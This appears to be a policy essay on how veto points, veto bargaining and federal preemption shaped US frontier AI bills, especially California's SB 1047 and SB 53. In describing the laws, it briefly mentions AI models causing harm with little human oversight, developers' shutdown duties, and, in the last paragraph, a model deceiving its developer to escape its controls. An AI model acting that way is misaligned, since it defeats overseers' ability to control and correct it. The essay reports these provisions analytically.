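# Veto Points and Frontier AI Bills in the United States, from SB 1047 to Federal Preemption

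## Veto points, preemption and what counts as blocking

Since 2024, some US lawmakers have tried to place legal duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models, while others have tried to remove such duties or bar states from imposing them. Some attempts of each kind have failed. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that both chambers of the state legislature had passed. On July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). Both decisions left existing law unchanged, but the veto spared AI developers new duties, while the Senate's vote left every state free to impose them.

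Here, "restraint" means new legal duties on AI developers, such as safety plans, audits, incident reports or liability. "Deregulation" means removing such duties, or barring states from imposing or enforcing them. Most of the disputed laws apply only to frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models, usually with more than 10^26 computing operations. Whether American institutions have blocked restraint, deregulation or both depends partly on the facts and partly on what counts as blocking.

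### Veto points and ordinary defeats

A veto point is a stage in lawmaking at which an actor can stop a proposal by refusing consent or by not acting. The idea comes from comparative politics. *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (Immergut 1990) used it to explain why doctors held off government health insurance in some European countries but not in others. Politicians in Switzerland, France and Sweden proposed similar reforms, and private doctors in all three objected. Swedish doctors lost the most, even though they looked strongest. Well over 90% of them belonged to a single association, and they were scarce, with 1,120 inhabitants to each doctor in 1959, against 940 in France and 710 in Switzerland.

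Immergut's explanation was the chain of decisions that a reform had to pass. A Swedish cabinet with secure majorities in both houses could settle a reform and count on parliament to ratify it. French governments of the Fourth Republic had no such majorities, so doctors with allies in parliament could overturn cabinet decisions there. In Switzerland, opponents could call a referendum. She concluded that veto power comes from the political system rather than from a group's own strength. In her account, a lobby wins when it finds someone at a weak point in the chain who is able and willing to reject the reform.

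In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) focused on the actors who can block change rather than the places where it can be blocked. He defined a "veto player" as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo; a body, such as a chamber, agrees by majority vote. He argued that change becomes harder as veto players become more numerous, further apart in their positions and more united internally. But counting veto players can mislead, as Tsebelis showed in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), because a player whose views lie between those of the others adds no obstacle. The others already rule out every change that player would refuse. His example is a French president from the same majority as parliament. American parties are too loose for a shared party label to guarantee this, and he counts the House, the Senate and the president as three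 players even when one party holds all of them.

Veto power therefore explains little until we know what its holder wants. Ganghof (2003) identifies a premise common to all this work, that an actor with veto power will use it to further her own interests. *Veto Points Revisited* (2021), a comparison of health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary, adds that an opposition's ability to block through veto points depends on how stable the parties' relations are with one another and with their voters.

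A bill that cannot win a majority in the chamber where it starts is defeated in the ordinary way, because too few members support it, and not blocked at a veto point. The distinction is less clear when a second chamber votes down a bill that the first has passed. The vote is an ordinary majority decision within the second chamber, but from the first chamber's perspective it is a refusal by a body whose consent the bill needed.

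### A bill in Sacramento and a bill in Washington

Suppose a California state senator introduces a bill requiring every frontier developer to report a serious safety incident to the state within three days. The bill goes to a policy committee and, if it would cost the state money, to the appropriations committee as well. A majority of each committee's members must vote to advance the bill, so a committee can kill it by never advancing it. The bill then needs 21 of 40 votes on the Senate floor. In the Assembly, it must pass through committees again and win 41 of 80 votes on the floor. If the Assembly has amended the bill, the Senate must vote again to accept the changes.

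California has no filibuster, so these majorities are enough to pass an ordinary bill. But they are majorities of all the seats, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. Tsebelis calculated that under such a rule in the European Parliament, a proposal needs two thirds of the members present when a quarter are absent. In the California Assembly, if 20 of the 80 members didn't vote, a bill would need 41 of the remaining 60 votes, or 68%.

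The governor acts last and can sign the bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. Overriding a veto requires two thirds of each chamber (27 senators and 54 Assembly members). The threshold varies by state; Illinois requires three fifths of each chamber.

Suppose a member of the US House proposes a national reporting rule with a ten-day deadline. A House committee can hold the bill without a vote, although 218 members can force it out by signing a discharge petition. The majority party's leaders can decline to bring it to the floor. If it gets there, it needs a majority of those voting, which is 218 when all 435 members vote. In the Senate, another committee can hold the bill, and a minority can then filibuster it, extending debate to prevent a final vote. Ending debate normally takes three fifths of the Senate, so 41 senators can stop a bill that the other 59 support. The final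 vote takes only a simple majority.

Because of the filibuster, Tsebelis treats the Senate as a supermajority body, whatever its formal rule on passage. A party that holds the presidency and both chambers still needs votes from the other side for most significant laws. Tsebelis uses this to explain why the political scientist David Mayhew found no significant difference in the number of important laws passed under divided and unified government. The main way around the filibuster is budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget legislation pass by simple majority. The Byrd Rule excludes provisions without a real budgetary purpose from reconciliation bills.

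Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it. If he does neither, the bill becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned and thereby prevented its return, in which case the bill dies. Two thirds of those voting in each chamber can override a veto, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes.

Courts are outside both sequences. A judge can block a law only after somebody sues, and by then the law usually exists, which is one reason to treat a court as a different kind of veto point. Tsebelis deliberately leaves courts out of his basic count, but they matter for AI laws. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, the task force can challenge a state law for regulating commerce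 between states in a way the Constitution forbids, for covering ground where federal regulations already displace state rules, or on any other legal ground. JD Supra's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update* reports that several companies have begun filing their own challenges.

### How federal law displaces state law

Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a legal primer for Congress, divides preemption into express and implied forms. Preemption is express when the text of a federal statute or regulation bars states from regulating some matter. It is implied when courts infer the same result from a federal law's structure and purpose, on either of two grounds. Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant,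 that it leaves no room for state rules, even ones that would not interfere with federal rules. The Supreme Court has found field preemption in nuclear safety and locomotive equipment. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when a state rule is an obstacle to what Congress set out to achieve.

An express preemption clause that covered incident reporting would override California's hypothetical three-day rule. Without such a clause, the rule would still be preempted if a court found that Congress had taken over the whole field of frontier AI safety. A claim that developers cannot obey both laws would probably fail, because sending the same report to both governments within three days would also meet a ten-day federal deadline. A challenger could still argue that the shorter deadline frustrates a federal aim, such as a uniform national system,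 but the outcome would be hard to predict. The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety. However, the Congressional Research Service describes the Court's use of that presumption as inconsistent, and several federal appeals courts have stopped applying it to express preemption clauses since a 2016 Supreme Court decision.

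Preemption also varies in how much room it leaves the states. Ceiling preemption forbids states to go further than the federal rule. A common wording bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. The Supreme Court enforced this wording strictly in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, striking down California's slaughterhouse rules even though slaughterhouses could comply with both the state and federal rules. Floor preemption displaces weaker state rules but lets stricter ones stand. A guide from Duke University (2022) describes a floor as an express preemption clause with a savings clause for stricter state law. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, under which states have set tougher water standards than the federal government's.

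The argument for a ceiling is that manufacturers can plan with certainty around one rule, without many uncoordinated regulators changing the terms. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, answers that a ceiling puts the whole decision in one institution at one time, so a captured agency or outdated information can lock in a bad standard that no other regulator can correct. A floor lets states and courts respond. His argument has some force for AI, where the facts change within months, though it assumes that states will use that freedom well.

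A moratorium bans making or enforcing state AI laws for a fixed period, and it need not come with any federal rule. The original text of the 2025 proposal, which Hung quotes, barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law that regulated AI models or systems. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, says that it would have replaced the state laws it displaced with "essentially nothing", while leaving generally applicable laws alone. Such a moratorium fits a category described by Nash (2010) in *Null Preemption*, in which the federal government chooses a "zero level" of regulation and also stops the states from filling the gap. Nash's main example is the Environmental Protection Agency, which argued that it had no authority over greenhouse gases from car exhausts and then denied the states the waiver they needed to regulate them.

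Nash thinks null preemption is rarely justified, because the federal government's belief that no rule is best does not show that it should stop states from deciding for themselves. He allows an exception where federal regulation would cost more than it is worth and state rules would impose substantial costs on other states. President Trump's November 2025 complaint about a patchwork of 50 state regimes is roughly this kind of argument, and its strength depends on how much the state rules differ. Nash also finds null preemption more acceptable when Congress, rather than the executive branch, both declines to regulate and preempts the states.

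The table gives the deadline a developer would face for reporting an incident in three states under each design. Where a design includes a federal rule, that rule's deadline is ten days.

| Federal law | California (three-day rule) | A state with a 30-day rule | A state with no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 days | 30 days | no duty |
| Ceiling | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Floor | 3 days | 10 days | 10 days |
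| Moratorium without a federal rule | no duty | no duty | no duty |

The ceiling loosens the rule in California and tightens it in the other two states, so the same bill can deregulate in one place and regulate in another. Senators who filibuster it preserve California's stricter duty, but they also prevent the state that has no duty from getting one.

### When a refusal counts as blocking

A veto point blocked a measure only if three things are true:

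1. A majority in the body that proposed the measure wanted it.
2. An actor able to refuse did so, whether by a vote, a veto or inaction.
3. The measure would otherwise have taken effect.

Condition 1 excludes bills that never had support. A recorded floor vote is the best evidence of support, but it is weaker evidence when the measure is one clause of a large package, since members may vote for a budget bill even if they dislike its AI provision or don't care about it. Condition 2 excludes bills that their sponsors dropped for lack of interest.

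The third condition concerns what would have happened without the refusal, which is easier to judge when the refusal came late in the sequence. When a governor vetoes a bill that both chambers have passed, only the governor's consent was missing, so the condition holds unless a court would have struck the law down. It is much harder to judge when a committee shelves a bill in its first month, because the full chamber, the second chamber or the governor might have rejected the bill anyway. A House bill that dies in a Senate committee could equally have died by filibuster a month later. Showing that a committee blocked a bill, and did not merely refuse it, therefore requires evidence about how the later votes would have gone.

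Even a refusal that passes the test may not block a measure permanently. A measure is blocked if no law results, delayed if a law results later, and diluted if a weaker law results. Suppose that California's governor vetoes the three-day bill and a year later signs one with a ten-day deadline. The first bill never becomes law, but developers still become subject to a duty to report, a year later and in a weaker form, so the duty has been delayed and diluted. Nobody could have known this in the months after the veto, so classifying a recent bill as blocked is always provisional.

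Bills can also be diluted without a veto. Tsebelis observes that in presidential systems the legislature in effect makes the executive a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and it does best to choose the version it likes most among those the executive would accept. A governor who signals that he will refuse a three-day deadline may therefore receive a bill with a ten-day deadline and sign it. The record then contains no refusal, though it may contain an earlier draft. Researchers usually trace this kind of influence by comparing drafts with the final text, but this method can mislead, because sponsors sometimes ask for more than they want so that they have something to concede.

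### Why the baseline matters

Tsebelis remarks that people's opinion of institutions that make change hard will depend on whether they like the status quo, and he was surprised how often others overlooked this. He also noted in 1995 that "default solution," meaning whatever follows if nobody acts, would be a more exact term than "status quo."

Before California passes its three-day rule, the default is that developers have no duty to report. A committee that shelves the bill, a governor who vetoes it and a filibuster against a similar federal bill all preserve that default. Once the rule is in force, the default is a duty to report within three days. A state senator who wants to repeal it has to get a bill through the same committees, both floors and the governor. A member of Congress who wants to preempt it needs 60 votes in the Senate, outside reconciliation, so the same filibuster rule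 now protects the state duty.

Veto points affect supporters and opponents of restraint somewhat differently. A developer that does business nationwide may have to meet California's rule whatever the other 49 states do, so supporters can change the developer's default by winning in a single large state. Opponents can then seek repeal in that state or preemption in Congress, both of which have their own veto points. They can also go to court, where one judge may suspend the law without any legislature's consent.

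The actual baseline changed during this period. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, no state had a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. By July 2026, Bullock could list three, in California, New York and Illinois. The audits that the Illinois law requires had not yet begun when he wrote, but the duty would start if nobody acted.

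## SB 1047: a committee's amendments and a governor's veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and the legislature had passed it by the end of August. Wiener gave up several of its stronger provisions before it passed, most visibly when the bill was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the weakened bill on September 29.

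### What the final bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models." Until 2027, a model would have been covered if its training both used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company would also have counted as a developer if it fine-tuned somebody else's covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year. The dollar thresholds would have stayed in the statute and risen only with inflation.

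The developer's duties concerned "critical harms." These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition also covered other harms of comparable severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

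The bill required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, not those that others had downloaded. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version on request.

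Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test results detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. This prohibition was the most demanding part of the bill because it could keep a finished product off the market.

Other duties continued for as long as the model was in use. From January 1, 2026, the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior executive had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The developer had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves) or a failure of its controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk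 of a critical harm. Developers could not stop employees, contractors or unpaid advisers from taking safety concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. The main penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximums would be $20 million and $60 million. This penalty applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer skipped an audit without causing such harm or posing such a threat, the attorney general could ask a court to order compliance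 but could not collect this penalty.

### What changed in the Appropriations Committee

Several committees had already worked on the bill before August, and not all of them weakened it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, describes a version that set up a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models, which became known as the Frontier Model Division. According to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*, June amendments confined the bill to very large models, clarified who was liable for modified versions, and dealt with open-source developers' objections to the shutdown requirement. Around the same time, the State Assembly's privacy committee proposed removing a "limited duty exemption," which had let developers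 avoid most of the bill's duties by determining that a model was not dangerous. Its staff said the proposed changes would both strengthen and clarify the bill.

The Appropriations Committee puts its more expensive bills on a "suspense file" and decides them together at a single hearing, where the chair reads out the results. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), a transcript of the August 15 hearing, shows how little of the decision takes place in public. The chair, Buffy Wicks, had 315 bills to get through, and for most of them she read a number, an author, a few words on the subject, and the outcome. For SB 933, on AI-generated images, she announced "hold in Committee," meaning it would not go to the floor, and gave no reason. The committee also held three of the twelve bills she read out under Wiener's name.

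Wicks took two sentences to announce that SB 1047 would pass with "author's amendments" to its reporting and auditing requirements and to CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. Nobody debated the bill. At the end of the hearing, she said the text of the amendments would be online on Monday.

Her summary left out the changes that attracted the most attention. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury, and changed the legal standard for developers. The table lists the main differences.

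| Subject | Before the August amendments | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | No division; the existing Government Operations Agency writes regulations, and a Board of Frontier Models approves them |
| False statements to the state | Criminal penalties for perjury | Civil penalties |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" that the model is safe | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
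| Civil penalties where no harm has occurred | Broadly available | Available only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Fine-tuned models | A threshold in computing operations | The same threshold, plus a cost above $10 million |

Eliminating the Frontier Model Division probably mattered less than changing the legal standard. The attorney general had always been responsible for enforcement, and the Board of Frontier Models survived, with the governor appointing five of its nine members. A developer could have read "reasonable assurance" as requiring something close to a guarantee, whereas "reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, which courts have long applied. The limit on penalties changed the purpose of enforcement, since the state could now fine a careless developer only when harm had happened or was imminent.

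Much of the pressure for the amendments came from AI companies. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) reports that lawmakers accepted proposals from Anthropic and others, partly to accommodate open-source developers. In a July letter, Anthropic had asked Wiener to drop the new agency and focus on deterring actual harm rather than enforcing rules before harm occurred. Wiener said he had accepted many of the company's requests, but not all. *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) also describes the amendments as a response to industry advice.

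The committee's own contribution is harder to determine. Wicks opened the hearing by warning that the state's budget was tight, so her committee had its own reason to want the Division gone, since a new agency would cost money. The perjury penalty and the standard of care had little to do with the budget. All of the changes were formally Wiener's own, and the transcript contains no demand from Wicks or anyone else. But Wiener knew that Wicks could hold the bill without explanation, and that he would soon need 41 votes on the Assembly floor and then Newsom's signature. Any of these could have led him to compromise. The Los Angeles Times reported a view that the amendments weakened the bill but made the Assembly more likely to pass it.

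### Supporters and opponents

Wiener carried the bill for several advocacy groups, known in California as the bill's sponsors. Teri Olle of the Economic Security Project and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice testified alongside him at a committee hearing that CalMatters transcribed. Wiener told the committee that legislators had waited too long to act on data privacy and social media and should not repeat that mistake with AI. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that he called the bill a "commonsense measure" that wrote into law commitments the large AI companies had already made. If the companies were keeping those commitments, the bill would have added little to their costs and would mainly have affected a company that stopped keeping them.

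The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Anthropic had declined to support the earlier version, but after the amendments its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was likely to be subject to the bill, called it a tough decision but said that California should probably pass it.

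OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate the national security risks of frontier models and that a state law could slow progress and push engineers and companies out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it, as did Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, and many young AI companies, which feared it would stifle innovation in the state. The $100 million threshold exempted almost all start-ups, so their concern was largely about indirect effects. Many built products on models that Meta and others released for anyone to download, and they expected fewer such releases if the original developer might be held responsible for what other people did with a model.

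Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* treats the central question of the debate as whether to blame the technology or the person who used it when AI causes harm. The final bill took a middle position. It required a developer to take reasonable care over harms that its model might "materially enable," including through modified copies, but not to guarantee that nobody would misuse the model. Opponents replied that a developer could not know in advance what a court would consider reasonable for such a new technology. The objection was fair, since no court had yet applied the standard to frontier models, but negligence law creates the same uncertainty whenever a new product appears.

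Some of the most important opponents were members of Congress. On August 15, the day of the committee hearing, Zoe Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him in its current form. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They wrote that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected demonstrated harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, that methods for testing models were still immature, and that the bill would damage open-source development. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, declared her opposition the next day. Bustamante notes that both Lofgren and Pelosi welcomed the veto, and that Lofgren wanted the issue handled federally to make compliance easier for companies.

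These representatives had no vote in Sacramento, but they appealed to Newsom, the one person who could stop the bill alone. This fits Immergut's account of lobbies that succeed by finding a willing actor at a weak point in the chain of decisions. The representatives were Democrats, like Newsom, Wiener and most of the bill's supporters in the legislature. Anyone counting vetoes by party would have expected no obstacle, because Democrats controlled the senate, the assembly and the governorship.

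### The votes and the missing override

The committee votes show little open resistance. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024), which draws its data from the legislature's website, lists a 5–0 vote in a Senate committee on May 16. Open States also lists an 8–0 vote in an Assembly committee on June 18. Two Republicans in the first vote and three in the second were not recorded on either side. Bustamante gives the totals for the three floor votes.

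| Floor vote in 2024 | Ayes | Noes | Seats with no vote cast | Ayes needed to override a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, May 21 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 27 |
| Assembly, August 28 | 48 | 16 | 16 | 54 |
| Senate, August 29 (accepting the Assembly's changes) | 30 | 9 | 1 | 27 |

Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine over the summer, even though the bill had become weaker. Wiener still had far more than the 21 votes he needed. In the Assembly he had 48 votes, seven more than he needed. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists Wicks, the Speaker, Robert Rivas, and two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, among those 48.

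If everyone had voted on an override as they did in August, the Senate would have exceeded the two-thirds threshold by three votes and the Assembly would have fallen six short. The Assembly would have fallen short because the threshold is two-thirds of all members, including those who don't vote. Of the 64 Assembly members who voted, 48 (75%) supported the bill. If the threshold were based only on votes cast, as in Congress, 43 would have been enough.

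On paper, then, supporters needed only six of the 16 seats with no recorded vote. That was probably harder than it sounds, because California members who dislike a bill but do not want to offend its author often withhold their votes instead of voting no. Some members who voted aye in August might also have been unwilling to defy a governor of their own party.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows that SB 1047 reached Newsom on September 9. *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) gives his deadline as September 30. He vetoed the bill on September 29, four weeks after the legislative session ended. FastDemocracy lists the bill's last action as "Consideration of Governor's veto pending," and no override vote followed. In practice, a governor's veto in California is final, whatever the margin by which a bill passed. The legislature has not overridden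 one since around 1980, when Jerry Brown was governor, although Democrats have held two thirds of both chambers for much of the past decade.

### Newsom's reasons and the replies

In his veto message, Newsom accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said a California-only law might be justified while Congress did nothing. He mainly objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate.

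Newsom argued that a model's size and cost are a poor guide to how dangerous it is. But the bill's thresholds only determined who had to run tests, and the test results then determined whether the developer could release the model. A developer needs to know whether the law applies before training starts. There is no model to test at that point, but the developer knows its budget and how much computing power it plans to use. Newsom's objection still has some force, because a company whose huge model proved harmless would also have had to pay for the protocol, the audits and the yearly statements.

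Newsom also warned that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. The bill partly addressed this concern by letting the Government Operations Agency change the computing threshold every year, but the agency could not change the minimum training cost of $100 million. If a company had spent $20 million training a model on biological data and the model could help design a pathogen, it would have been exempt however low the agency set the computing threshold. This gap was real, but it does not by itself justify leaving the largest models unregulated, and a lower minimum would have put duties on the small companies that many opponents wanted to protect.

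His third complaint was that the bill took no account of whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is mostly accurate, since the duties did not vary with use, apart from an exception for conflicts with federal contracts. Whether that is a defect depends on the harm. A rule about biased hiring decisions should apply where employers use AI to hire. The harms in SB 1047 are different, because someone planning a cyberattack could use the same general-purpose model that another customer uses to write emails, and will not announce the purpose. For such harms, a regulator has little choice but to look at the model itself. The duties also fell on the developer, so a shop that used a covered model to answer its customers would have had nothing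 to file.

Newsom's other decisions that month suggest that he meant this objection and preferred to regulate particular uses of AI. Bustamante records Newsom's statement that he had approved 17 laws on generative AI in 30 days, and describes the other AI laws he signed as mainly about deepfakes and digital likenesses. The eight members of Congress had asked for a similar emphasis.

Newsom concluded that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Wiener replied that the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from US policymakers. Newsom was comparing SB 1047 with a better law that nobody had yet written, while Wiener was comparing it with no law at all. People might well relax too much after an incomplete safety law passes, but Newsom offered no evidence that they would. The same worry applies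 to the companies' voluntary commitments, which the public also hears about and nobody can enforce.

Finally, Newsom wanted regulation to rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Wiener called it absurd to suggest that the bill lacked such a basis, since leading AI researchers had helped to shape it. This reply is weaker than it sounds. Hinton and Bengio were experts, but so were some of the bill's opponents, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng. In 2024 there was little direct evidence either way about whether frontier models could cause harm on the scale the bill described. Wiener also complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Those criticisms are compatible, because a law can be too strict with harmless large models and too lenient with dangerous small ones.

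### Did the veto block the bill?

The veto meets all three conditions for blocking. First, majorities in both chambers wanted SB 1047. The evidence for this is unusually good because they voted on it as a separate bill. The margins may overstate their enthusiasm, since legislators who expect a veto can support a bill with little risk to themselves, but Newsom had not announced a decision when they voted. Second, his refusal is on record. Third, only his consent was missing, since the bill would have become law if he had neither signed nor vetoed it by September 30.

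The audits and the main penalties would not have started until 2026, and CalCompute depended on the legislature funding it. A developer might also have sued, for instance by arguing that the duty to publish safety protocols violated the First Amendment. No one can know how a court would have ruled, but striking down that duty would not necessarily have invalidated the rest of the law.

The Appropriations Committee diluted SB 1047 rather than blocking it, and the Frontier Model Division helps show how much the committee stage changed. The Senate had voted 32–1 for a bill that included the Division, so a majority of the proposing body had accepted it, although the margin is weak evidence of how many senators cared about this one provision. By the end of the committee stage, the Division was gone. But the third condition is not met, because Newsom rejected the bill even without the Division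 and so is very unlikely to have signed a version that kept it. Even without the August amendments, California would almost certainly have had no frontier AI law at the end of 2024.

The amendments also helped bring Anthropic over to the bill's side, which made it harder for opponents to claim that no serious developer could accept such rules, and they may have won votes on the Assembly floor. Newsom still vetoed the bill, but this only delayed some of its duties. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which required California's developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. SB 53 did not require yearly outside audits, and no later California law that year did.

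## How the threat of a veto shaped SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In veto bargaining, legislators write a bill that they expect the executive to sign. The governors of California and New York signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act, respectively, into law in 2025, after each state's legislature had passed a stronger bill.

### Why legislators offer less than they want

Suppose bills are scored from 0 to 10 by how much they demand of developers, with 0 meaning no new duties. Most legislators want an 8, the governor wants a 3, and everyone prefers whichever outcome is closest to their own score. Without a new law, the score stays at 0, three points from what the governor wants. The governor would therefore sign a bill scoring 5, which is two points away, but veto a 7, which is four points away. The limit is 6, so legislators who know the governor's views will send a bill scoring just under 6. If they overestimate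 the limit, they will get a veto and will probably aim lower next time.

This roughly describes California, where the governor must accept or reject a policy bill as a whole. New York's chapter amendments give the governor more power. She can tell legislative leaders which changes she wants and sign the bill only if they agree to pass them in the next session. In effect, she makes the last offer. Legislators who want an 8 still prefer a 3 to nothing, so in principle she could get exactly the law she wants. But because she signs first, the legislature could then refuse to pass the changes and keep its 8, though its leaders will need her signature on many other bills.

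Bargaining under the threat of a veto, unlike an actual veto, leaves no refusal on record, so the best evidence of the threat's effect is what the same legislature had been willing to pass before. A bill's strength also can't be reduced to one number. SB 53, for example, is weaker than SB 1047 in most respects but stronger in a few.

### From Newsom's expert group to SB 53

Newsom had complained in his veto message that SB 1047 did not rest on an empirical analysis. After the veto, he commissioned one from a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. The group's final report, published in June 2025, favored more transparency from developers, reporting of harmful incidents, whistleblower protections and third-party assessments.

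Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, without waiting for the report, and the Senate passed it on May 28, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Assembly amendments of September 5 added the main duties on developers through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the core of the law, according to a Senate floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill on September 12. The Senate accepted the changes the next day by 29 votes to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

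The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), contains direct evidence that its drafters had Newsom in mind. Its opening findings credit the working group with "sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence" and cite the governor's report by name. The law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, also says that the law reflects the group's work and that the final version left out the "kill switch" and third-party audits in earlier proposals.

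Newsom's expected reaction is the best explanation for most of Wiener's retreat from SB 1047. Both chambers had passed that bill with votes to spare, and only the governor had stopped it. Unless the 2024 elections had changed the legislature a great deal, Wiener did not need to give up audits or the limit on releases to win a majority. FastDemocracy lists 59 Assembly members in favor of SB 53, 11 more than had voted for SB 1047, so the narrower bill was also easier for legislators to support.

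SB 53 did not closely follow Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047. In 2024 he had objected mainly to choosing models by their size and cost, but SB 53 still uses the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a test based on the developer's revenue. He had also warned about smaller, specialized models. SB 53 exempts them too, though its findings state that they may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need another law. Newsom signed it anyway. SB 53 differed from SB 1047 mainly in what it required of the companies it covered, which suggests that the weight of those duties mattered more to him than his veto message implied.

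### What SB 53 dropped, kept and added

The table compares SB 53 with the final text of SB 1047, as the California Legislature sent it to Newsom.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing | More than 10^26 operations, whatever the cost |
| Developers covered | All developers of such models | All for the basic duties; only those with yearly revenue above $500 million for safety plans |
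| Safety plan | A detailed protocol that an outsider could check; redacted copy published | A published framework on how the developer "approaches" ten topics |
| Limit on release | No release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | None; the developer publishes a report at or before release |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
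| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; attorney general can seek damages | No duty of care; attorney general can seek only civil penalties |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
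| Main penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%; only after harm or under an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation; no harm needed |
| Start | January 1, 2025; audits and main penalty a year later | January 1, 2026 |

The most important provision lost was the limit on release. Under SB 53, a large developer whose tests show an unreasonable risk must publish a summary of its risk assessment and may then release the model, unless its own framework commits it to withholding the model.

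SB 53 also has a weaker rule than SB 1047 on which incidents developers must report, which the table doesn't show because it lists only deadlines. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. SB 53 counts such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, or if a catastrophe follows, so the state may learn of the theft too late to prevent the harm. SB 53 does not require an injury for one kind of event. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and materially increases catastrophic risk.

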